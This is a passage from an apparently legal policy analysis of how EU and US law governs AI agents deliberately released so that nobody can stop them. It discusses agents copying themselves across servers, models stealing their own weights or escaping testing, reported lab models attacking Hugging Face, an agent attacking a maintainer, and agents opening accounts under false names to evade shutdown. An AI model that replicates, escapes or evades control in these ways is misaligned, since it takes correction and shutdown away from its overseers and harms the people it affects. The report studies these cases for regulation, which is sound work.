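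The duty to write scenarios, at least, is better read as including deliberate release, because a provider can hardly assess self-replication properly while ignoring the simplest reason a model would attempt it, that a user told it to. But a provider that modelled only escapes could reasonably argue that it had complied. Adding the words "whether or not a person intended it" to the definition would settle the matter. The Commission has said it will consider formal updates to the Code at least every two years, so it should take up the question by 2027.

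### What is an acceptable risk in the hosted case?

After the analysis, a signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may continue to develop, offer or use the model only if it is. The signatory writes its own criteria and must justify them to the AI Office. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model's ability or people get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before proceeding, if necessary by withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

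The chapter mentions adjusting "licenses or usage restrictions" as a way to restrict a model. A company that sells access could use such terms to require every customer who runs an agent to keep a working way to stop it. The suggested safeguards also include vetting users, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and giving agents identifiers that others can recognise. Signatories must monitor their models after release. One suggested method, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, could reveal abandoned agents.

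The Code doesn't require any of these particular measures. The provider's duty is to keep the overall risk acceptable, so it isn't in breach just because one customer releases an agent. A provider could reasonably conclude that a single agent selling freelance work poses no systemic risk, since the Act reserves that term for harm that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. That conclusion would be harder to defend for a model that thousands of customers could release. The Code treats a risk as more serious if it is hard to reverse or if a few people can trigger it, and both are true of deliberate release.

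In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt find that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against it. They also warn that leaving so much to providers' discretion could weaken the limits on agents. In the hosted case, the customer is not malicious, so measures against misuse may not cover her. The company also decides for itself whether to include launches like hers in its analysis.

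The incident reporting rules wouldn't cover the launch either. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for certain violations of fundamental rights. An agent running without an owner isn't one of these incidents. The rule on models that steal their own weights wouldn't apply to an agent that copies only its harness and notes to another server.

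### After the weights are public

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some paperwork. They don't have to keep technical documentation for authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free licence that lets people use, change and share it, publish its weights, architecture and usage information, and not monetise it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, and their providers must meet all the obligations in Article 55 even if they publish the weights.

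The exemption makes no difference to safety for models below the systemic-risk line, because Article 55 does not apply to them anyway. If Qwen3.6-27B is below the line, EU law requires Alibaba to summarise the training data but not to find out whether the model can copy itself.

For a systemic-risk model, the provider's security duties continue until the weights "are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This is sensible, since protecting weights from theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them. The security duties also don't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. After publication, the provider must still gather information about how the model behaves and report serious incidents. The Code suggests watching software repositories, forums and social media for patterns of use. This might reveal a popular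 guide to building self-sustaining agents, but it wouldn't let the provider stop such an agent.

Before publication, signatories must choose safeguards that suit their release strategy and are robust enough against people who retrain the model, so they cannot rely on the model's refusals alone. The chapter gives delaying publication of the weights as an example. A provider could first offer the model only through its own service, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if the results are reassuring.

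Signatories can do less testing if a model is no more dangerous than an existing one, but the Code sets stricter conditions for this comparison than publishers have set for themselves. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This rule would make it harder for ten publishers to raise the risk in ten small steps, but they could still do so because each could call its own step minor.

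### Does retraining a model make someone its provider?

The man in the open-weights case changes the model before he launches it. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. In symbols, the test is

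$$C_{\text{mod}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{orig}}$$

Anthropic estimated in 2023 that training away a model's refusals costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so he would fall short by a factor of more than 30. If he can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training used, the test uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations for a systemic-risk model and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for any other general-purpose model. One A100 chip performs at most about $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so he would need to run it at full speed for about 350 years to reach the higher figure and three and a half years to reach the lower one.

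He also hasn't placed anything on the market, since he uses the altered model himself. An ordinary user of downloaded weights is therefore not a provider of the model on either ground.

People who publish "uncensored" versions for others usually do not count as providers either, which is harder to justify. They then have fewer duties than the company that tried to make the model refuse, even though they make it easier to release. Removing refusals takes little computing but could greatly change the systemic risk, which is one of the changes the Commission says it cares about. The compute figure is only indicative, so the Commission could treat such a publisher as a provider if the change in risk were large enough. It has also said that its approach may change as technology develops.

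### When the developer launches the agent

The safety chapter protects well against an engineer who acts alone. Signatories must defend against insiders, such as disgruntled employees and senior management. They must keep a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices the company doesn't manage. They must also check the backgrounds of people with access and periodically test the integrity of staff. In 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard, which is hard to reconcile with these requirements, although the Code lets each company specify how capable an insider it plans for.

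The chapter describes insider threats as "hostile operations", which poorly fits an engineer who frees a model out of sympathy, but the alerts would work the same way whatever the motive. If the engineer got the weights out, the company would have to report the breach within five days of learning of it, because the rule covers unauthorised people as well as models that copy their own weights.

The security rules address theft, so they don't help if management approves the launch. The company must still judge the risk acceptable, because signatories promise to do so before using a model as well as before selling it, but nobody outside the company has to agree. In the Code's example arrangement for larger companies, an executive who doesn't also run research or products monitors the risks.

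Management might also argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model still in development, because the legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this exclusion a structural gap, because OpenAI's escaped models were in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face.

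Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute public. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model gets out of testing and affects the EU market.

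Scannell's objection is much weaker for a deliberate launch. A company that sends an agent out to sell translations to European customers has chosen to put it to work and can't easily call that a test. The Commission also considers that internal use counts as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for people in the EU or affects their rights. It treats all versions that a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model, so a company that already sells an earlier version would struggle to argue that the Act doesn't cover a stronger one it keeps for itself.

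It is less certain whether Article 55 applies when an engineer secretly launches a wholly new model. The company itself has not put that model on the market, so on Scannell's view Article 55 might not yet require it to secure the weights. Under the Code, providers should manage risk throughout development, but the Code binds only companies that have signed it.

### Who has signed, and what can the Commission do?

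The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign the month before, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the list. Most of the companies most committed to open weights were therefore absent, though Article 55 still binds them if their models pose systemic risk. For models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, including several of the Chinese open models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss, providers have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

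The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the main ones as demanding information, evaluating models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall could stop an agent running on a hosted model within hours, but it would do almost nothing against one running on downloaded weights.

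The Commission also has few people for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A year earlier, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and notes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu puts the number of companies at more than 30. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about their agents' break-ins after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It reported no finding against either company as of October. *‘AI must remain under human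 direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's questions included one about escape, asking whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has said the requests cover how companies monitor the use of their models, which could extend to customers who abandon their agents.

Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The rules give the Commission enough power over a company that sells access to a frontier model or launches one itself, but much less over small open models, which may fall below the systemic-risk threshold.

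Members of the public can now complain to the AI Office about a provider they suspect of breaking the rules. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had nobody to complain to in February 2026. Someone in his position today could complain to the AI Office, but would first have to find out which model the agent ran on.

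## What must the person or company that launches the agent do under the EU AI Act?

The Act's rules for AI systems apply to a person who launches an agent, but as of December 2026 they require very little of that person. The main duties for users of AI don't start until December 2027, and they apply only to "high-risk" systems. A general-purpose agent may never count as one.

A launcher's duties depend on whether they count as a deployer, a provider or both, and then on what the agent is for. Three hypothetical launchers in the EU illustrate this. A hobbyist, out of curiosity, does what the man in the open-weights case does, and tells his agent to support itself by selling translations. A small company builds a similar agent on a hosted model, lets it trade under the firm's name and destroys the credentials as a publicity stunt. A criminal builds one to run investment scams and send him part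 of the takings, then gives up control, hoping the police won't connect him to it.

### Is the launcher a deployer?

Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrows the exclusion to natural persons engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity". The small company is therefore a deployer, and the criminal almost certainly is too, because he runs the scam for money.

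It is less clear whether the hobbyist is a deployer. If his agent only posted poems from a prepaid server, he would clearly fall within the exclusion. Selling translations to strangers every week looks like a business, but he keeps none of the money and practises no trade himself. A court could reasonably decide either way, but the stronger argument is that he is a deployer, because buyers need the same protection whether they pay a man or a wallet that the agent holds. The same analysis applies to the customer in the hosted case.

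The words "under its authority" raise another difficulty, because the hobbyist has no authority over the agent once he has destroyed the passwords. If he then stopped being a deployer, he could end his duties by doing what they ought to prevent. A more sensible reading is that he used the agent under his authority when he wrote its instructions and started it, and that he remains answerable for that use.

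Manita and Amari argue that the Act's division between providers and deployers cannot settle a case where the "deployer" is an agent with no legal standing. Their main example is the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh. But whoever installed and started that agent would be the obvious candidate for deployer, however hard to find. The problem does arise when a released agent sets up a different agent for a purpose no human chose. Only persons and bodies can be deployers, so the second agent might not have one.

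### Can the launcher also be the provider?

The Act defines the provider of a system much as it defines the provider of a model, but someone who builds a system can also become its provider by putting it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes starting it for one's own use, so this definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* reproduces, can cover people who build a system for themselves.

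All three launchers join a model to a harness, write the instructions and connect a wallet. That probably makes each of them the provider of a new AI system, although none is the provider of the model inside it. Someone who signs up for a finished agent product is only a deployer, and the product's maker is the provider. Many launchers would fall between these cases, for instance by installing a ready-made harness such as OpenClaw and choosing a model for it. The Act has no rule on how much assembly counts as development.

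The exclusion for personal use covers only the obligations of deployers, so a hobbyist could be exempt from those and still have a provider's duties. Someone who launches an unsigned agent anonymously could argue that they are not a provider, because the definition of a provider requires the use of one's own name or trademark. The wording allows this argument, although it would be perverse to reward anonymity.

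The hobbyist would gain little by publishing his agent under an open-source licence. Article 2 exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, and those are the rules most likely to matter to him.

### Is a general-purpose agent high-risk?

A system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety check, or its intended use can appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The list does not include selling translations or running an investment scam. When the European Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

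The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. General-purpose agents are hard to classify this way because people can use them for almost anything. Ordinary systems are hard to classify too. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

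The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes such uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many companies advertise theirs for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

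Taken literally, the draft guidelines would make everyone who uses a broadly marketed agent product the deployer of a high-risk system, even if they use it only to sell translations. If the small company had bought such a product instead of building its own, it would eventually have all the duties in Article 26. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider can also avoid this result by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials.

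The draft guidelines would probably not affect the hobbyist, who built his agent himself and has no brochure or manual, only a prompt. The prompt, "Earn money however you can", gives the agent a very broad purpose, but the guidelines concern how a provider presents a system to others. They would therefore affect buyers of finished products more than people who build their own agents, although the builders have more control over whether anyone can stop the agents.

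### When somebody changes the purpose

Article 25 covers systems that become high-risk after their release. A deployer or other third party becomes a system's provider if they change its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Anyone who puts their own name on a system that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies it, also becomes its provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these rules.

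An employer might hire the hobbyist's released agent as a freelancer and have it rank job applicants, which is an employment use under Annex III. The employer would then arguably have changed the agent's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system that it cannot control.

Under Article 25(2), the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, rewrote the provision in July 2026. It specifies that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The hobbyist could describe how he built the agent, but he couldn't give anyone access to it without the passwords.

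The original provider doesn't have to help the new one if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An agent company could avoid the duty with such a statement, though under the draft guidelines a statement alone might not keep its own product out of the high-risk category. In any case, Article 25(2) is written for new providers that want to comply, and someone planning to give up control of an agent has no reason to ask for its documentation.

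### What Article 26 will require

Article 26 contains the main duties of people who use high-risk systems. These deployers must:

- take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions,
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority,
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights,
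- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, as far as those logs are under their control.

Deliberate release would immediately breach several of these duties. A launcher without the passwords can't suspend the agent, and a human overseer who can't intervene has no real authority. Article 26 therefore comes close to prohibiting the deliberate release of high-risk systems, although it doesn't mention release. The duty to keep logs is weaker because it no longer applies once the launcher gives up control of them.

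Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt read Article 26 more narrowly. In their view, deployers need only observe the system passively and suspend it when a risk arises. The provider must design oversight measures, but it isn't clear that the deployer must implement them. This concerns them because the deployer may be best able to control an agent in use. But even passive observation requires some access to the agent, so a launcher who cut every connection would still be in breach.

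The provider of a high-risk system has a more direct duty under Article 14. It must build the system so that a person can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A launcher who built the agent would have this duty too, and would breach it by leaving out such a control. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt doubt that people can always halt an agent safely or reverse what it has done, and both would be harder if the agent replicated.

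These duties apply only to agents in the high-risk category. For example, EU law will require a human overseer for a program that ranks job applicants, but not for one that copies itself between rented servers and sells translations.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would supervise compliance. Until December 2027, therefore, the duties in Article 26 do not apply to anyone who launches an agent, whatever the agent does.

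Some agents could remain exempt even after that. The Act exempts most systems in service before a cut-off date until somebody significantly changes their design. The Omnibus explains that one unit in lawful use by that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. If each copy of an agent counts as another unit, a high-risk agent launched before the cut-off could keep producing exempt copies for years. An agent that rewrites its own code might eventually change its design enough to lose the exemption, but by then perhaps nobody could make it comply.

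The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies at every level of risk. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", without guaranteeing any particular level. The small company has this duty today, but it could satisfy it with a training course and still throw away the credentials.

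Who supervises an agent depends on who made it. The AI Office alone supervises most systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their general-purpose model. This would usually include the developer case, while national authorities supervise other deployers, including the small company. If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to step in. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, during which an agent replicating at the pace of the Palisade chain could make many copies.

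### Prohibited practices and transparency

Two sets of rules already apply to agents that are not high-risk. One is Article 5, which bans certain practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents.

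The criminal's agent could well violate Article 5's ban on manipulation, which covers deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. The techniques only need to have this effect, so he couldn't defend himself by arguing that the agent chose them. But Article 5 doesn't ban launching an agent that nobody can stop, and an honest translation business breaks none of its rules.

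The Omnibus added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. A deployer violates them only by using a system for that purpose. If a released agent accepted a commission for such images without its launcher's knowledge, the launcher would probably not be liable as a deployer.

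Providers face a stricter test. They must not put a system into service if it foreseeably and reproducibly generates such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A man who removed the refusals from an image-making model and built an agent on it might violate this rule even if he never wanted the images. The Act has no similar rule for deliberate release, but lawmakers could add one that bans anyone from putting into service an agent that can copy itself and that no identified person can stop.

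Article 50's transparency requirements have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. According to AKOS, providers of systems on the market before August had until 2 December to start marking.

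Deployers have fewer transparency duties. For example, they must disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, but nobody does that for the text a released agent publishes.

If the hobbyist is a provider, he must therefore now ensure that his agent tells customers it is an AI and marks its translations. This keeps customers from being misled, but it doesn't show them whom to contact or give anybody a way to stop the agent. The matplotlib maintainers already knew they were dealing with an agent when it attacked Shambaugh.

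### What each launcher owes

The table shows how the Act applies to the three launchers in December 2026, assuming each built their own agent. Article 5 also bans them from putting certain systems into service, whatever the level of risk.

| Question | Hobbyist | Small company | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer? | Uncertain, because the agent trades but he earns nothing | Yes | Almost certainly |
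| Provider of the agent? | Probably | Yes, since it trades under the firm's name | Probably, unless he can rely on his anonymity |
| High-risk system? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Main duties now | Make the agent identify itself as AI and mark its output | The same, plus support for staff's AI literacy | The same as the hobbyist, and no harmful manipulation |
| Article 26 duties | None | None | None |
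| Duty to keep a way of stopping the agent | None | None | None |

If the small company used its agent after December 2027 for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, it would need a human overseer and a way to suspend the agent, and it could not lawfully destroy the credentials. The same would apply to the hobbyist if he chose such a use. Even if the personal-use exclusion applied to him, he would still have to build in a way to stop the agent, because he is a provider.

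### Many hands

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt also find that deployers do not have to anticipate or mitigate new malicious uses of agents, such as somebody repurposing or hijacking one. Apart from Article 5 and some narrow transparency rules, a deployer's main duty is to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. This matters even when the launcher means no harm. An abandoned agent with a wallet and working accounts is an attractive target, and its owner can't install a security fix or shut it down if somebody hijacks it. Even if the small company foresaw this, it could still have no duty to prepare for it.

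They trace much of the Act's difficulty with agents to a "many-hands problem", the same division of knowledge that Reed and colleagues describe. Under the Act, model providers inform system providers, who inform deployers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt object that deployers may still lack the details and the technical means they need to monitor or override an agent. Companies that supply the tools an agent uses often fall outside the Act's main categories, and their duties depend largely on contracts with the providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus exempts free and open-source tools from the contract requirement, so the maker of an open-source harness does not need such a contract.

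In a deliberate release, the launcher knows the plan, but the Act mostly requires information to be passed down this chain to the launcher. The model company and the host would need information from the launcher, who doesn't have to tell them anything if the agent is not high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt suggest that the AI Office or a similar body pool the information that companies already supply under the Act. This would help against deliberate release only if launchers also had to report something useful, such as who can stop the agent.

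### Is criminal law a better tool?

There is a good case for leaving people like the criminal to criminal law. A man willing to defraud pensioners won't appoint a human overseer just because Article 26 requires it, and more paperwork would mostly burden honest users. Under criminal law, courts consider his intent, and police have powers to search his home and seize his computers. The two kinds of law can also work together. When EU lawmakers added the new bans to Article 5, they noted that states could still prosecute the same conduct under criminal law, as long as they did not punish anyone twice for it.

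That argument is convincing for the criminal but barely addresses the hobbyist and the small company. If the hobbyist's agent sells honest translations and pays its server bills, a prosecutor can charge him only if launching it was itself an offence. The small company is the most likely of the three to comply with an ordinary regulatory duty, because it has a registered address and a reputation to protect. It would probably have kept the credentials if the law had required it to.

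## What do American state laws and liability rules add?

A small company that destroyed its agent's credentials as a stunt would break no rule about AI in California, New York or Illinois either. All three states' laws on the most advanced models bind the companies that train the models, not the people who launch agents. An American launcher's legal risks come mainly from older law, through computer-crime statutes and lawsuits by anyone the agent harms.

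### Whom the state laws bind

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose group revenue was over $500 million in the previous year.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which that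 state's governor signed in July 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

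The compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. Qwen3.6-27B probably falls short of the EU's threshold, and it would reach about 6% of the higher threshold if Alibaba trained it on as much text as its earlier models. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller models might also come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

A developer's location matters less than its size. New York's law covers models operating even partly in the state, so it could cover a Chinese developer whose model is large enough and runs on a launcher's server in Brooklyn. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that California's SB 53 is not expressly limited to Californian developers and may also apply outside the state. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be much harder.

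All three laws require a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The developer must also publish a report when it makes a new model available, and regularly send state officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework. But the developer writes the framework itself, and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current safety frameworks have no threshold for replication, so they contain no promise about it for a state to enforce.

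Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) describes one such case, in which an outside group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors there will check whether a developer followed its framework, but they won't have to assess whether the framework should cover deliberate release.

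### Does an agent "evade" someone who wanted it uncontrolled?

The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
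- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision",
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user".

Evading control usually means escaping someone who is trying to exercise it. An agent doesn't evade the control of a man who has destroyed his passwords and wants it to run. If he later changes his mind and the agent follows his original order to ignore him, it arguably does evade his control.

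The wording also covers a model that evades its developer. In the hosted case, this would happen if the company closed the customer's account and the agent opened another under a false name. In the open-weights case, the developer gave up control when it published the model, so there is little control left to evade. The wording therefore covers some deliberate releases, but mostly after someone has tried to stop the agent.

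The phrase about human oversight fits deliberate release better because it applies regardless of how the lack of oversight arose or whether anyone wanted it. A developer assessing catastrophic risk can't reasonably ignore agents that users choose to leave unsupervised. However, the phrase applies only to cyberattacks and the listed crimes. It would cover an agent that runs investment scams, since theft includes "theft by false pretense", but not one that sells honest translations.

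Even the scam agent would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage. A million copies that each stole $1,100 would exceed that amount, but the state would have to show that the million thefts were a single incident.

The incident-reporting rules have a lower threshold, requiring a developer to report a "loss of control" of a frontier model that causes even one death or bodily injury. None of the three laws defines the term or specifies whose control matters, so an attorney general could argue that the term includes a release the user intended. Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition, people may raise false alarms over minor events and misjudge early signs of serious ones. The developer can report only what it discovers, and in the open-weights case it might never learn which model the agent ran on.

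In the developer case, the laws deal better with an engineer who acts alone than with management. The company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". If management launches the agent, the company may not have "deployed" the model, because deployment means making a model available to a third party. The company could then argue that it doesn't have to publish a report on the model, but it would still have to follow its framework, which must address catastrophic risk from internal use.

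California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a substantial danger through catastrophic risk. A plan to launch a modest self-sustaining agent might not break the law or pose such a danger.

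The New York and Illinois laws allow a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file. Despite that wording, an ordinary launcher can't be in breach, because only large developers have to file the statement.

### What SB 1047 would have changed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have gone much further. It covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Critical harm included mass casualties or $500 million in damage caused by an AI that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

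The bill extended these duties to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, some modified copies, and copies combined with other software. Before releasing a model's weights openly, a developer would therefore have had to consider what people might turn the model into.

The clause on retrained copies was oddly drafted. Read literally, it covered only retraining that cost more than $10 million, and removing a model's refusals costs far less. But the man in the open-weights case also puts his model in a harness, so his copy would probably have counted as one combined with other software.

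Other parts of the bill were poorly suited to deliberate release. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, which left out downloaded weights. Developers also had to report safety incidents, including a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", but a released agent acts at its user's request.

The bill's penalties were heavier than those in SB 53. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For any model above the $100 million threshold, that maximum would have exceeded $10 million. The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability onto customers in exchange for access to the model.

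Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be equally dangerous. The Palisade experiment and Guan and colleagues' worm support that objection on replication. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and weaker duties. A California Assembly committee analysis described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

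### The Morris worm and computer crime

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program onto the early internet to expose weaknesses in computer security. He didn't mean to do any damage. The program asked each machine whether it already had a copy. Administrators might have programmed their machines to falsely answer yes, so Morris designed the program to copy itself anyway one time in seven. It copied itself far too often, and computers around the United States slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing the program, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

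A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to access computers without authorization, but not that he intended to cause harm. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000.

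Congress has since rewritten the provision, but the Morris case remains a useful precedent for self-copying agents. Someone who tells an agent to spread by breaking into computers could not defend himself by claiming that he expected it to be harmless. Losing the ability to stop the agent would not help him either, since Morris couldn't stop his program.

The precedent doesn't help against an agent that rents its servers, because the hosting company has authorized it to use them. California's Penal Code also prohibits introducing a "computer contaminant". The definition mentions self-replicating worms, but it concerns programs that act without the permission of the owner of the information they affect. An agent that copies only itself, and only to machines it pays for, seems to fall outside both laws.

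The hardest case is one in which the launcher told an agent to rent servers, and the agent broke into some when its money ran out. A prosecutor would have to prove that the launcher intended the break-in. It would help if the launcher had told the agent to survive "by any means", but a conviction would be unlikely if the agent had been told to obey the law.

### Suing the launcher

A victim who sues the person who launched an autonomous AI doesn't have to prove a crime. In California, people must generally pay for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property, according to the Legislature's analysis of a 2025 bill. Starting an agent that can spend money and contact strangers, and then destroying the only means of stopping it, looks like a clear failure to take such care.

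That bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because "used" is in the past tense, the rule covers someone who launched an agent but no longer controls it. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted" and notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

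Courts had begun to reject this excuse without a statute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

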